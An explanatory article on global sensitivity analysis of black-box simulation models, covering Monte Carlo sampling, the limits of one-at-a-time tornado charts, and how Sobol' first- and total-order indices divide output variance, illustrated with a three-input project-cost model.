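# Global sensitivity analysis as an explanation of black-box simulation models

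## What does it mean to explain a simulation model through its inputs?

Global sensitivity analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding out which inputs of a computer model are responsible for the uncertainty in its output. The analyst varies all the uncertain inputs together, runs the model many times, and works out how much of the spread in the results each input accounts for. Hydrologists, nuclear-safety engineers and epidemiologists use it, mostly on models too large for anyone to understand by reading them. The standard definition of the wider field, sensitivity analysis, goes back to Andrea Saltelli. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) defines it as the study of how to apportion the uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its input.

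### Models, inputs and outputs

A simulation model is a computer program that turns a list of input values into an output of interest. It can be written y = f(x), where y is the output, x is the list of inputs x1, x2, ..., xk, and f is everything the program does with them. Saltelli and colleagues work through a small model of the early days of an epidemic. Two equations give the rates at which the number of infected people and the number of people who can still be infected change. The inputs are how often people meet, how likely a meeting is to pass on the infection, the rates at which infected people recover or die, the birth rate, and the migration rate. From values for these six inputs, the program calculates the number of infected people on a given day.

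Almost anything the analyst can change may count as an input. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) includes starting conditions, constraints and even the choice between rival model structures, which a programmer can code as a switch that selects one version of the model for each run. The analysis can't show the effect of anything the analyst keeps constant. Saltelli and colleagues describe a modeller who varies the physical quantities but not the resolution of the computational grid, and discovers afterwards that the grid had a dramatic effect on the result.

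The analyst also has to choose which output to study. The Joint Research Centre's methods guide, *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, recommends analysing the answer to the question that prompted the modelling rather than the raw output. If a program predicts the concentration of a contaminant at every place and hour, the output to study might be the total area above a safety threshold at one chosen time.

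### Why the code is not enough

A patient reader can reason about what a program with two equations and six inputs will do, but not one with hundreds of inputs. Having the source code helps less than one might expect. Each line may be clear, but according to IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, f as a whole can hardly ever be written down as a formula and studied. The only way to learn what the program does with a given set of inputs is to run it on them.

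There are far too many sets of input values to try them all. A model with 100 inputs, each limited to a low and a high value, has 2^100 possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Running them all at a billion runs per second would take about forty trillion years.

The analyst also cannot study the inputs separately and add up the results, because inputs interact. Two or more inputs interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the epidemic model, the program multiplies the contact rate by the chance of infection per contact, so doubling the contact rate has a large effect when that chance is high and none when it is zero. A model with k inputs has up to 2^k − 1 separate and joint effects, which is 7 for three inputs and 1,023 for ten.

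Complexity on this scale leaves room for abuse as well as confusion. Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, quotes a 1981 warning by Hornberger and Spear that "judicious fiddling" can make a complex simulation model produce virtually any behaviour its owner wants, often with a structure and parameter values that still look plausible. Even someone who wrote every line of such a model may not know which assumptions its main result depends on, and an outsider is less likely still to find out.

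The problem is tractable because most inputs usually turn out not to matter. Saltelli and colleagues compare the distribution of importance among inputs to the distribution of wealth in nations, since a few inputs create almost all the uncertainty. Much of the field relies on this pattern, although it is an observation from practice and no theorem guarantees that it will hold for a new model.

### What Monte Carlo simulation gives, and what it leaves out

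Monte Carlo simulation means running a model many times on randomly drawn inputs to see the distribution of its output. The analyst first gives every uncertain input an input distribution, which specifies the values it may take and how likely each one is. These distributions come from measurements, the literature or experts, and Saltelli and colleagues note that choosing them is often the slowest and most expensive step. The computer then draws one value for each input, runs the model, records the output, and repeats this perhaps a thousand or ten thousand times.

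Suppose that ten thousand runs of the epidemic model put the number of infected people on day 30 anywhere between 200 and 9,000. A health ministry can see that its forecast is very uncertain, and it can calculate an average, a worst case or the probability of exceeding the number of hospital beds. But the outputs alone do not show whether the uncertainty comes from the contact rate or the recovery rate, because every input varied in every run.

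The computer also recorded the inputs, so one can plot the output of each run against the value that a single input took in that run. A slope or curve suggests a strong input, while a shapeless cloud of points is a fairly good sign of a weak one. Saltelli and colleagues cut the plot into thin vertical slices and average the output within each slice. If the average changes from slice to slice, the input matters. Much of the theory of global sensitivity analysis is about replacing each plot with one or two numbers, because inspecting hundreds of plots is impractical.

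### The statistical terms

Most global methods use *variance*, the usual measure of spread, as a proxy for uncertainty. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For example, the total of two dice has a mean of 7 and a variance of about 5.8.

A *conditional expectation* is the average output given some knowledge of the inputs. The expected total of two dice is 9.5 if the first shows a six and 4.5 if it shows a one. Likewise, the average within a thin slice of the scatterplot is the expected output given the value of one input. Knowing the first die also reduces the variance of the total from about 5.8 to about 2.9, which is the second die's contribution, so the first die accounts for half of the variance. Sobol' indices, the best-known measures in the field, extend this reasoning to any model.

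Two inputs are *independent* when learning the value of one gives no information about the other, as with the dice, and *correlated* when it does. A person's height and weight are correlated, since learning that a stranger is two metres tall would raise anyone's guess of their weight. Statisticians often reserve "correlated" for a straight-line relationship, but Razavi and colleagues use it for any statistical dependence between inputs, which is the sense needed here.

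Razavi and colleagues distinguish correlation from interaction, which are easy to confuse. Correlation is a property of the input distribution, while interaction is a property of f. Two independent dice interact if the output is their product, because an extra point on one die adds more when the other shows a six than when it shows a one. Most methods assume independent inputs, and their results are hard to interpret when the inputs are dependent.

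### Local and global analysis

The older and simpler approach is *local*. The analyst picks a baseline, changes one input slightly while holding the others fixed, and divides the change in output by the change in input to estimate a derivative. This takes little computation, and it is the right tool for very small disturbances around a well-known operating point.

A local analysis, which ranks inputs by the output's derivatives at a baseline, can go badly wrong when the inputs are truly uncertain. Saltelli and colleagues show this with a model that multiplies each of four independent inputs by 2 and adds the results. The derivative of the output is 2 for every input, so a local analysis rates all four as equally important. But the inputs have standard deviations (the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the average) of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the most uncertain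 input produces about 53 per cent of the output's variance and the least uncertain about 3 per cent. Multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its input corrects the ranking here because the model is a sum whose derivatives are the same everywhere. For a model that curves or contains interactions, a derivative taken at the baseline doesn't show how the output responds elsewhere.

A *global* analysis varies all inputs at once across their whole ranges, so the measured effect of each input is an average over many settings of the others. It requires more model runs and more statistics, which may explain its slow spread. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, collected 16,513 documents in a literature search and found that global methods still account for only about a fifth of publications on sensitivity analysis. They suspect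 that the algorithms put off non-specialists and that many modellers see no reason to leave familiar local methods.

### Three aims

The question "Which input is most important?" has no single answer. Saltelli observes that experts using different measures can rank the same model's inputs differently, and he attributes this to a failure to state the objective beforehand. Analysts have settled on three usual aims.

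*Prioritisation* means finding the input most worth learning about. If each uncertain input has a true value that research could uncover, the input to study first is the one whose discovery would reduce the variance of the output the most. Since nobody knows the true value in advance, the analyst averages the reduction over all the values the input might turn out to have. The choice is therefore a bet, and Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that someone who measures a different input could get lucky and reduce the variance by more. The bet also assumes that all inputs cost the same to investigate. They rarely do, so a sensible planner would weigh the ranking against the cost of each study.

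*Fixing* means finding inputs that can be held at any value in their range without noticeably changing the spread of the output. Setting these inputs to constants simplifies the model and reduces the computation needed for later analyses. An input that has little effect by itself may have a large effect in combination with others, so IMMM-SFA advises modellers to consider both kinds of effect before they fix any input.

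Analysts use *mapping* to find which input values lead to an output region of interest. They sort the runs by whether they landed in that region, then look for input values that set the two groups apart. In an example from IMMM-SFA, mapping might show that population growth above 25 per cent leads to unacceptably high energy demand. Mapping also helps modellers trace the causes of physically impossible results when debugging.

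*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists a further aim from risk assessment, called variance cutting, which means choosing which inputs to fix so that the output variance falls to a target level. IMMM-SFA treats this as a form of prioritisation, which seems reasonable, although the analyst has to choose a whole group of inputs at once and interactions within the group affect the choice.

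### Origins

In the 1920s and 1930s the statistician Ronald Fisher developed the design of experiments, a set of methods for varying several causes at once so that a limited number of trials reveals their effects. These methods suited costly and noisy physical experiments. Most computer models, by contrast, always give the same output for the same inputs, and some are fast enough to run thousands of times. In the 1970s Cukier and co-workers, whose method was first used in chemistry, varied all the inputs of a model simultaneously, each at its own frequency, and recovered the influence of each input from the frequencies present in the output. Ilya Sobol', a mathematician in Moscow known for his work on Monte Carlo methods, generalised this approach in a paper published in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993, which introduced the indices named after him.

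Saltelli, Stefano Tarantola and others at the Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, did much of the work of turning the mathematics into a routine tool. They developed ways to estimate the indices and wrote handbooks for modellers. A conference series on the subject began in 1995 and still meets every three years. The 2008 *Primer* is dedicated to Sobol', who died in Moscow on 9 December 2025, aged 99. In their tribute, *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) write that the question that motivated his work was how much of the uncertainty in the output each uncertain input causes.

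### A three-input example

One very small model can serve as a test case for all these methods:

Y = 2·X1 + 4·X2·X3

Y is a project's deviation from its planned cost, positive for an overrun and negative for a saving. The three inputs are independent and uniformly distributed on [−1, 1]. An input is 0 when the planners' assumption about it holds exactly, and Y is 0 when all three inputs are 0.

This formula is useful because readers can check a method's results against it. With a real simulation model, the analyst has only a table of inputs and outputs. An explanation based on that table shows which inputs drive the output and how strongly, given the input distributions, but it does not describe how the code works inside. Two programs written in different languages would therefore receive identical explanations if they always returned the same outputs for the same inputs. A wider input distribution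 for X1 would raise the importance of X1 even if the code stayed the same.

For many purposes, people want an explanation of a model through its inputs. The Joint Research Centre lists among its own results the finding that uncertainty in transport emission inventories comes more from variability in driving habits than from uncertainty in engine data. A ministry can act on this finding by surveying drivers, without anyone first reading the model's source code.

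## What does a tornado chart show, and when does its ranking mislead?

Many people first meet sensitivity analysis in a tornado chart, which ranks a model's inputs by how far each one moves the output. Each input has a horizontal bar, and the widest is at the top, so the stack narrows downwards like a funnel cloud. Two different calculations produce charts that look alike, and PetroWiki's *Tornado diagrams*, a glossary entry for petroleum engineers, describes both. In the classical version, the analyst moves one input at a time away from a baseline, while in the other, software computes the bars from Monte Carlo simulation runs. Unless the caption states the method, a reader can't tell what the bars measure.

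### Building the chart one input at a time

The analyst first chooses a baseline, usually the best guess for every input, and runs the model once. The analyst then picks a low and a high value for each input. In health economics these are plausible but extreme values, according to *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary page from the York Health Economics Consortium. For each input in turn, the analyst runs the model once at the low value and once at the high value, keeping all other inputs at the baseline. The distance between the two outputs is the input's *swing*. The chart shows each swing as the length of a bar and sorts the bars by length. A model with k inputs needs 2k + 1 runs, or 21 for ten inputs.

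The ranking depends as much on the low and high values chosen for each input as on the model. Some analysts vary every input by the same percentage, which treats a carefully measured quantity and a guess as equally uncertain. They can avoid this problem by choosing ranges that the inputs are equally unlikely to fall outside.

Two runs per input also cannot show whether the output follows a curve, as Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*. If a crop fails in both very cold and very hot years, the two extreme temperatures give about the same poor yield, so the swing is close to zero even though temperature strongly affects the harvest.

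### One model, several rankings

For the project-cost model, Y = 2·X1 + 4·X2·X3, the obvious baseline is 0 for all three inputs. Moving X1 from −1 to 1 takes Y from −2 to 2. Moving X2 or X3 alone doesn't change Y, because the other stays at 0, which keeps their product at 0, so the chart has only one bar, for X1.

The overrun Y reaches 6 when all three inputs equal 1, and in a Monte Carlo simulation of the model, a quarter of the runs fall outside the range from −2 to 2. A planner would wrongly conclude from this chart that only the first assumption matters and that the overrun cannot exceed 2.

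The chart depends on the baseline. The swing of X1 is always 4, but the swing of X2 is eight times the absolute value of X3 at the baseline, and the swing of X3 is eight times the absolute value of X2 at the baseline.

| Baseline (X1, X2, X3) | Swing of X1 | Swing of X2 | Swing of X3 | Widest bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | X1 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | three-way tie |
| 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 6 | X3 |
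| 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | X2 and X3 |

In the third row, X3 has the widest bar and X2 the narrowest, although the two inputs have the same role in the formula. If the analyst drew the baseline at random from the input distributions, X1 would have the widest bar a quarter of the time and the narrowest another quarter.

In the manual for its spreadsheet simulation tool Crystal Ball, Oracle warns that tornado results depend heavily on the base case and advises repeating the analysis with several different base cases. The advice is sound, but it leaves the user with several rankings and no rule for combining them.

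### The ball in the cube

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, give a geometric argument against the one-at-a-time method. If every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the baseline at 0.5, the possible combinations fill a square for two inputs, a cube for three and a hypercube for more. A one-at-a-time step starts from the centre and moves at most half a unit parallel to an edge, so it can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. Every point tested therefore lies in the ball that just fits inside the cube.

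For an even number of inputs k, the ball fills a share of π^(k/2) / ((k/2)! · 2^k) of the cube. The share is 79 per cent for two inputs, 52 per cent for three (where the formula has a slightly different form) and 0.25 per cent for ten. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the last figure a very generous upper bound. With ten inputs, the points lie on ten lines that cross at the centre and have no volume.

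The volume argument is slightly weaker than it seems, because a thousand randomly chosen points have no volume either. But random points fall throughout the cube, so averages over them represent the whole, whereas every one-at-a-time point keeps nine of the ten inputs at their best guesses.

How much the analyst misses depends on the model. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2022), in *Interactions and computer experiments*, prove that the effects of changing inputs one at a time always add up to the effect of changing them all together if and only if the model is *additive*, meaning a sum of functions of one input each. The ten lines describe an additive model completely if the analyst takes enough points along each of them.

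One can rarely tell from outside whether a large program is additive. Multiplication is the most familiar source of interactions, but Borgonovo and colleagues show that a program can also create them by switching between formulas. If the value of X1 decides which of two formulas the program applies to X2, the two inputs interact even if each formula is a plain sum. Any "if" statement in the code could have this effect.

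### Charts drawn from Monte Carlo runs

Monte Carlo software builds the chart differently, from runs in which all the inputs varied together. It often uses *linear regression*, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best reproduces the output. Because the raw weights depend on the units of the inputs, the software converts each one to a *standardised regression coefficient*, the number of standard deviations the output changes when the input changes by one standard deviation. The chart shows these coefficients as bars.

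The fit's R² is the share of the output's variance that the weighted sum reproduces. An R² of 1 means the model behaved exactly like a weighted sum in these runs. Lumivero's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a help page for the spreadsheet add-in @RISK, warns that when R² is below 0.5, a similar simulation of the same model could rank the inputs differently.

For the project-cost model, the regression gives X1 a weight of 2 and X2 and X3 weights of zero. Raising X2 raises the cost when X3 is positive and lowers it when X3 is negative, and both cases are equally common, so the average slope is zero. The variance of Y is 28/9, of which the term 2·X1 contributes 4/3, so R² = 3/7, or about 0.43. The regression chart shows a bar of 0.65 for X1 and, at most, very short bars for X2 and X3 caused by random noise.

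The ranking is misleading even though X1 would come first in every rerun. The low R² is a useful warning that the bars leave out more than half of the variance, but it doesn't show which inputs are responsible for that variance.

A higher R² makes a misleading ranking less likely but does not rule out interactions. Borgonovo and colleagues describe an analyst who fits a weighted sum to a two-input simulation model and gets an R² of 0.749, with every coefficient highly significant. Adding squares, cubes and products of the inputs raises R² to 0.896, and the analyst concludes that the model multiplies its inputs. The model actually contains no products, and its interactions come from a switch between formulas. When the inputs are independent and R² is about 0.95, the bars leave out at most 5 per cent of the variance, so the order of the long bars is fairly reliable.

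Crystal Ball uses *rank correlation* instead. It replaces each value with its position in the sorted list and measures how closely the positions of the input follow those of the output. A relationship that rises steadily scores highly even if it is curved. Oracle acknowledges that the measure can fail when the output rises and then falls, or when an input or output takes only a few distinct values. An unimportant input can also get a long bar if it is correlated with an important one.

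Rank correlation also misses the interaction in the project-cost model, because high values of X2 occur equally often with high and low costs. Sandia National Laboratories' manual for Dakota, a toolkit for analysing engineering simulations, gives the same warning about correlation coefficients in general when interactions drive the output.

Crystal Ball's default chart, "Contribution To Variance", makes the problem worse. Oracle's *How Crystal Ball Calculates Sensitivity* explains that the software squares the rank correlations and rescales them to sum to 100 per cent, and says this is only an approximation. In the example, X1 would get almost 100 per cent, although it supplies 43 per cent of the variance. The rescaling removes the gap that a low R² would have exposed. Oracle still recommends this chart over the one-at-a-time version as more robust, which is reasonable advice for many models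 but doesn't help with this one.

@RISK can also sort the runs by the value of one input, divide them into equal groups and compare an output statistic across the groups. The usual statistic is the mean, which again gives X2 and X3 no bar. If the user chooses the standard deviation instead, with ten groups, its value for X2 ranges from about 1.2 in the middle groups to 2.4 in the outer ones. X3 behaves in the same way and X1 has no bar, so the same runs now produce the opposite ranking.

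The easiest safeguard is a scatterplot for each input. The points for X2 form a bow tie, narrow in the middle and wide at both ends. The Dakota manual treats this kind of change in spread as a sign of interaction.

### How common the one-at-a-time method is

For *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields. Of the 280 papers they kept, 41 per cent used a global method, 34 per cent moved one input at a time, and 25 per cent had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. The abstract gives 42 per cent as the share of deficient papers, while the 2017 preprint gives that figure as the one-at-a-time share when unclear papers are left out. Only 7 per cent of the 280 papers used a demonstrably linear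 model.

The use of global methods varied widely by field. More than 70 per cent of the papers in immunology and microbiology used them, compared with about 10 per cent in pharmacology and toxicology. In the preprint's count for medicine, 30 papers used one-at-a-time methods and 26 used global ones.

In a conference talk, Saltelli (2016) cited a keyword search in which only 4% of papers with a sensitivity analysis used a global one, well below the fifth that Tarantola and colleagues found. A keyword search misses papers that use a simple global method without naming it, and counts many that use the term "sensitivity analysis" for something else. The 2019 survey avoided both problems by reading the papers, but it covered only the most cited ones, which are probably better than average.

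In a newer review from investment analysis, Kozlova and Yeomans examined 131 articles on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay or change a project. They searched only for articles that mentioned sensitivity analysis, so the sample should, if anything, make the field's practice look better than it is. Yet 66 per cent varied one input at a time and 22 per cent varied two. Four articles used a global method, and only 6 per cent tested more than ten inputs.

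This is partly because researchers copy the methods of highly cited papers. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the economist Edward Leamer, add a less innocent reason. An honest global analysis may show that a project could end in either large losses or large gains, which the client may not want to hear.

In medicine and economics, authors often run a Monte Carlo simulation to show how uncertain the result is, then rank the inputs with a one-at-a-time tornado chart. Saltelli and colleagues find this puzzling, because scatterplots of the existing runs would give a global ranking without any more simulation.

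### What the one-at-a-time chart does well

The one-at-a-time method takes two runs per input, so a chart for ten inputs can be ready within three weeks even if each run takes a day. The analyst also knows which input caused each change in the output. A model is less likely to crash when only one input leaves its baseline value, although Saltelli and colleagues count the crashes in a global analysis as a benefit because they expose errors in the code.

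The chart also shows the direction of each input's effect, such as a higher price raising profit and a higher wage lowering it. A share of variance has no sign, so it leaves this out. Eschenbach (1992), in *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis*, recommends pairing the chart with a *spiderplot*, which draws the output as a line over several values of each input. The spiderplot handles fewer inputs but shows how far each one must move before the project breaks even.

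One-at-a-time runs can also follow a global analysis. Bibard, Martinetti and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative risk assessment for the introduction of bluetongue virus into mainland Europe*, modelled the risk that wind would carry infected midges from Sardinia. They calculated Sobol' indices for 18 inputs and displayed them as a tornado chart, a third meaning for this type of chart. They then varied the top-ranked inputs one at a time to learn the shape and direction of each input's effect.

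A tornado chart is better suited to questions about a specific change in one input than to questions about uncertainty. Borgonovo and Plischke (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis: A review of recent advances*, associate local methods with a deterministic mindset and global methods with uncertainty. A manager who wants to know what happens if the supplier raises the price by 10 per cent doesn't need an input distribution. If that is the only change, a single extra run of the model answers the question exactly. If several inputs change together, the one-at-a-time bars may not add up to the combined effect.

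### Adding interactions to the bars

Emanuele Borgonovo, a decision scientist at Bocconi University in Milan, has extended the tornado chart to deal with this case. Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, compare two definite states of a model, a base case and a changed case in which every input has its new value. Each input gets three numbers:

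- The *individual effect* is the change in output when this input alone moves from the base case to its new value.
- The *total effect* is the part of the whole change that disappears when this input alone goes back to its old value while the others keep their new ones.
- The *interaction effect* is the total effect minus the individual effect.

Moving all three inputs of the project-cost model from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 6. The individual effects of X1, X2 and X3 are 2, 0 and 0, as in the right-hand half of the ordinary chart. Setting X2 back to 0 while X1 and X3 stay at 1 lowers Y from 6 to 2, so the total effect of X2 is 4, all of it from interaction. The same is true of X3. X1 has a total effect of 2, with no interaction. The extended chart therefore ranks X2 and X3 first. The total effects sum to 10 rather than 6 because they include the joint effect of X2 and X3 twice, once for each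 input.

If all three inputs instead fall from 0 to −1, X1's individual effect becomes −2, but the interaction stays at +4 because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The project therefore overruns by 2 even though every input fell.

Computing the three numbers for all n inputs takes 2n + 2 model runs. For ten inputs that is 22 runs, compared with 1,024 to test every combination of old and new values. Borgonovo and Smith applied the method to a NASA model of the risks of a lunar mission and found that ignoring interactions could direct managers' attention to the wrong components.

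The ordinary tornado chart, which changes one input at a time, is sufficient when the changes are small enough, because interactions shrink faster than individual effects. If each input of the project-cost model moves from 0 to 0.01, the interaction makes up 2 per cent of the change in Y. At 0.1 it makes up 17 per cent, and at 0.5 it makes up half. The analyst can look for the threshold by trying changes of different sizes.

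Borgonovo and Rabitti (2023), in *Screening*, show that total effects are one-at-a-time effects calculated in the opposite direction, from the changed case back to the base case. An analyst can therefore draw one tornado chart starting from each case, and any input whose two bars differ in length interacts with at least one other input. Borgonovo (2017), in *From Infinitesimal to Finite Changes*, calls such charts generalised tornado diagrams.

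These charts still depend on the two states the analyst compares. If X1 and X2 rise to 1 while X3 stays at 0, the chart again omits the interaction between X2 and X3. Repeating the one-at-a-time steps from many random baselines removes this dependence, and the method of elementary effects does so with a modest number of runs.

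## How do Sobol' indices divide up the variance of the output?

A one-at-a-time chart ranks the inputs of the project-cost model differently depending on the baseline. Sobol' indices need no baseline because they average over the whole input distribution. They divide the variance of the output into shares, one for each input and one for each combination of inputs. For Y = 2·X1 + 4·X2·X3, three sevenths of the variance comes from X1 alone and four sevenths from the interaction between X2 and X3.

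### Splitting the model into terms

The first step is to write the model as a constant plus terms that each depend on a few inputs. With three inputs this gives

Y = f0 + f1(X1) + f2(X2) + f3(X3) + f12(X1, X2) + f13(X1, X3) + f23(X2, X3) + f123(X1, X2, X3)

A model with three inputs can be split into a sum of terms in endless ways. One could put the whole model into f123, the term that depends on all three inputs, and set the other terms to zero, which would be correct but useless. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, makes the split unique by requiring every term except the constant to average to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever the values of its other inputs.

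The condition determines each term in turn. Averaging both sides over all three inputs makes every term vanish except f0, so f0 is the average output, E[Y]. If X1 instead stays fixed while X2 and X3 vary, every term that contains X2 or X3 averages to zero. The right side shrinks to f0 + f1(X1), and the left side becomes E[Y | X1], the expected output given X1. Therefore

f1(X1) = E[Y | X1] − f0

Keeping both X2 and X3 fixed gives, in the same way,

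f23(X2, X3) = E[Y | X2, X3] − f2(X2) − f3(X3) − f0

The one-input term f1 is the curve through the slice averages of a scatterplot, shifted so that its mean is zero. The two-input term f23 is the part of the joint effect of X2 and X3 that their separate effects don't account for. The last term, f123, is what remains.

In the project-cost model the average output is 0, so f0 = 0. Given X1, the product 4·X2·X3 averages to zero, so f1 = 2·X1. Given X2 alone or X3 alone, the expected cost is still 0, so f2 and f3 are zero. The term f23 is 4·X2·X3, and the remaining terms are zero.

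However, the terms need not match the pieces of the formula. Suppose the planners can be wrong in only one direction, so that each input is uniformly distributed on [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. X3 now averages ½, so raising X2 raises the expected cost, and f2 becomes 2·X2 − 1. By symmetry, f3 is 2·X3 − 1. The interaction term shrinks to (2·X2 − 1)·(2·X3 − 1). The code still contains the same multiplication, but most of its effect is now attributed to the two inputs separately. The split therefore depends on both the program and the input distributions.

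### Why the variances add up

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances when the terms are uncorrelated, and the zero-average condition ensures that they are. For any two different terms, at least one input appears in one but not the other. For example, X2 appears in f12(X1, X2) but not in f1(X1). Averaging over X2 with X1 fixed leaves f1 unchanged and turns f12 into zero, so their product averages to zero. The same argument works for every pair of terms.

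Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, get from the sum of terms to the sum of variances by squaring both sides, subtracting the square of f0 and averaging. For the project-cost model, squaring gives

Y² = 4·X1² + 16·X1·X2·X3 + 16·X2²·X3²

The square of an input that is uniform on [−1, 1] averages 1/3. The first part therefore averages 4/3, the middle part 0 and the last part 16/9. Since Y has a mean of zero, the average of Y² is its variance:

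Var(Y) = 4/3 + 0 + 16/9 = 28/9

Dividing each term's variance by Var(Y) gives the Sobol' indices, which are shares that sum to 1. The share of f1 is S1 = (4/3) / (28/9) = 3/7, and the share of f23 is S23 = (16/9) / (28/9) = 4/7.

The argument assumes that the inputs are independent. If X2 tended to be high when X1 was high, the average over X2 would depend on X1, the products would no longer average to zero, and the shares would no longer add up in this simple way.

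The decomposition is older than computer simulation. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces it to the analysis of variance, which Fisher and Mackenzie introduced in 1923 for experiments with a limited set of settings. He credits the extension to functions of continuous inputs to Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, a paper about averages calculated from random samples. Hoeffding split a function into parts by averaging. Sobol' arrived at the same split in 1969 by building the function from simple step-shaped functions and grouping these by the inputs they contained.

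*On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990) turned the variance split into a method of sensitivity analysis by adding a Monte Carlo algorithm. In the 2001 paper, Sobol' called the indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm the main breakthrough, because it estimates the indices from the model's outputs alone.

### First-order indices: learning one input

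The *first-order index* of an input Xi is

Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the slice averages, which is the variance of the one-input term fi. A standard identity gives the index its practical meaning. The total variance is the variance of the slice averages plus the average variance within the slices:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xi]) + E[Var(Y | Xi)]

The second part is the variance the analyst should expect to remain after learning Xi. So Si is the share of the output's variance that learning Xi is expected to remove.

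Once the planners know X1, only the term 4·X2·X3 is still uncertain. Whatever the value of X1, the variance falls by three sevenths, from 28/9 to 16/9. The standard deviation falls by a smaller proportion, from about 1.76 to 1.33.

Learning X2 lowers the variance of the output for about 58 per cent of the possible values of X2 and raises it for the other 42 per cent. The remaining variance is 4/3 + (16/3)·X2², which is about 1.3 if X2 is 0 and about 6.7 if X2 is 1 or −1. In the second case, the planners learn that their forecast is more uncertain than they thought, because they now know that X3 has a large effect. The average remaining variance over all values of X2 is exactly 28/9, the same as the original variance, so S2 = 0. S3 = 0 for the same reason.

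*Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, a documentation page for the software package gsa-module, recommends the first-order index for prioritising inputs. Planners who can afford only one study should therefore investigate X1.

### Total-order indices: learning everything else

The *total-order index* reverses the situation. Suppose that the analyst learns every input except Xi:

Ti = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(Y)

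The total-effect index Ti is the share of the output variance expected to remain when every input except Xi is known. If the planners know X1 and X3, the cost can vary only through 4·X3·X2, whose variance is (16/3)·X3². This averages 16/9 over X3, and dividing by the total variance of 28/9 gives T2 = 4/7. By symmetry, T3 = 4/7. If they know X2 and X3, only 2·X1 can vary, so T1 = 3/7.

Another way to calculate Ti is to add the shares of all the terms that contain Xi. For X2 that means

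T2 = S2 + S12 + S23 + S123 = 0 + 0 + 4/7 + 0

Once all the other inputs are known, only the terms that contain X2 are still uncertain. With ten inputs there are 512 such terms, and the total-order index of X2 gives their combined share of the variance, so the analyst does not have to calculate each one.

Homma and Saltelli (1996) introduced this "total effect" index for a single input in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, and made it routine to use it alongside the first-order index. Owen finds the same quantity, defined for any group of inputs, in the English version of the paper by Sobol', so Sobol' shares the credit.

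The two indices for both versions of the example are as follows.

| Input distribution | Index | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | First-order (S) | 3/7 | 0 | 0 | 3/7 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | Total-order (T) | 3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 11/7 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | First-order (S) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Total-order (T) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

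When the inputs range over [−1, 1], X1 has the largest first-order index S but the smallest total index T. When they range over [0, 1], all three inputs have the same S, and X2 and X3 have a larger T than X1.

### What the sums and the gaps mean

First-order indices sum to at most 1 because they leave out the interaction shares, which cannot be negative. They sum to 1 when all the interaction shares are zero, meaning the model is additive. Total-order indices sum to at least 1 because they include every share at least once. The share S23 counts towards both T2 and T3, and a three-input interaction would count three times. The total-order sum is therefore also 1 only for an additive model. Shapley effects avoid this double counting by splitting each interaction among the inputs involved.

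Owen interprets the sum of the total-order indices as the *mean dimension* of the model, which is the average number of inputs per term, with each term weighted by its share of the variance. The project-cost model has a mean dimension of 11/7, or about 1.57, roughly halfway between that of a model with only separate effects (1) and that of a model with only two-input interactions (2).

A model that multiplies functions of its inputs can still have a low mean dimension. In the 2001 paper, Sobol' tests the method on a product of eight functions, one per input, of which two vary strongly and six weakly. Each strong input has a first-order index of 0.329 and each weak one 0.021, so first-order effects account for 78 per cent of the variance. Interactions between pairs add about 20 per cent, more than half of it from the pair of strong inputs. The 219 interactions of three or more inputs account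 for the remaining 2 per cent. The total-order indices are about 0.50 for a strong input and 0.04 for a weak one, and their sum, the mean dimension, is about 1.24.

An analyst can use this to replace a model with its low-order terms and know the error in advance. Sobol' proves that the average squared error, divided by Var(Y), is 1 minus the sum of the shares of the terms kept. For a version of the eight-input product with only one-input and two-input terms, this ratio would be about 0.02. Sobol' credits the chemist Herschel Rabitz with suggesting that low-order interactions dominate in many models, and an analyst can use the indices to check this for a particular model.

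The gap Ti − Si is the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving Xi. A gap of zero means that the input acts on its own, as X1 does in the example. A large gap means that the input's effect depends on the values of other inputs, but it doesn't show which ones. If four inputs had the same gap, they could interact in two pairs or all together, and the analyst would need the two-input shares to tell which.

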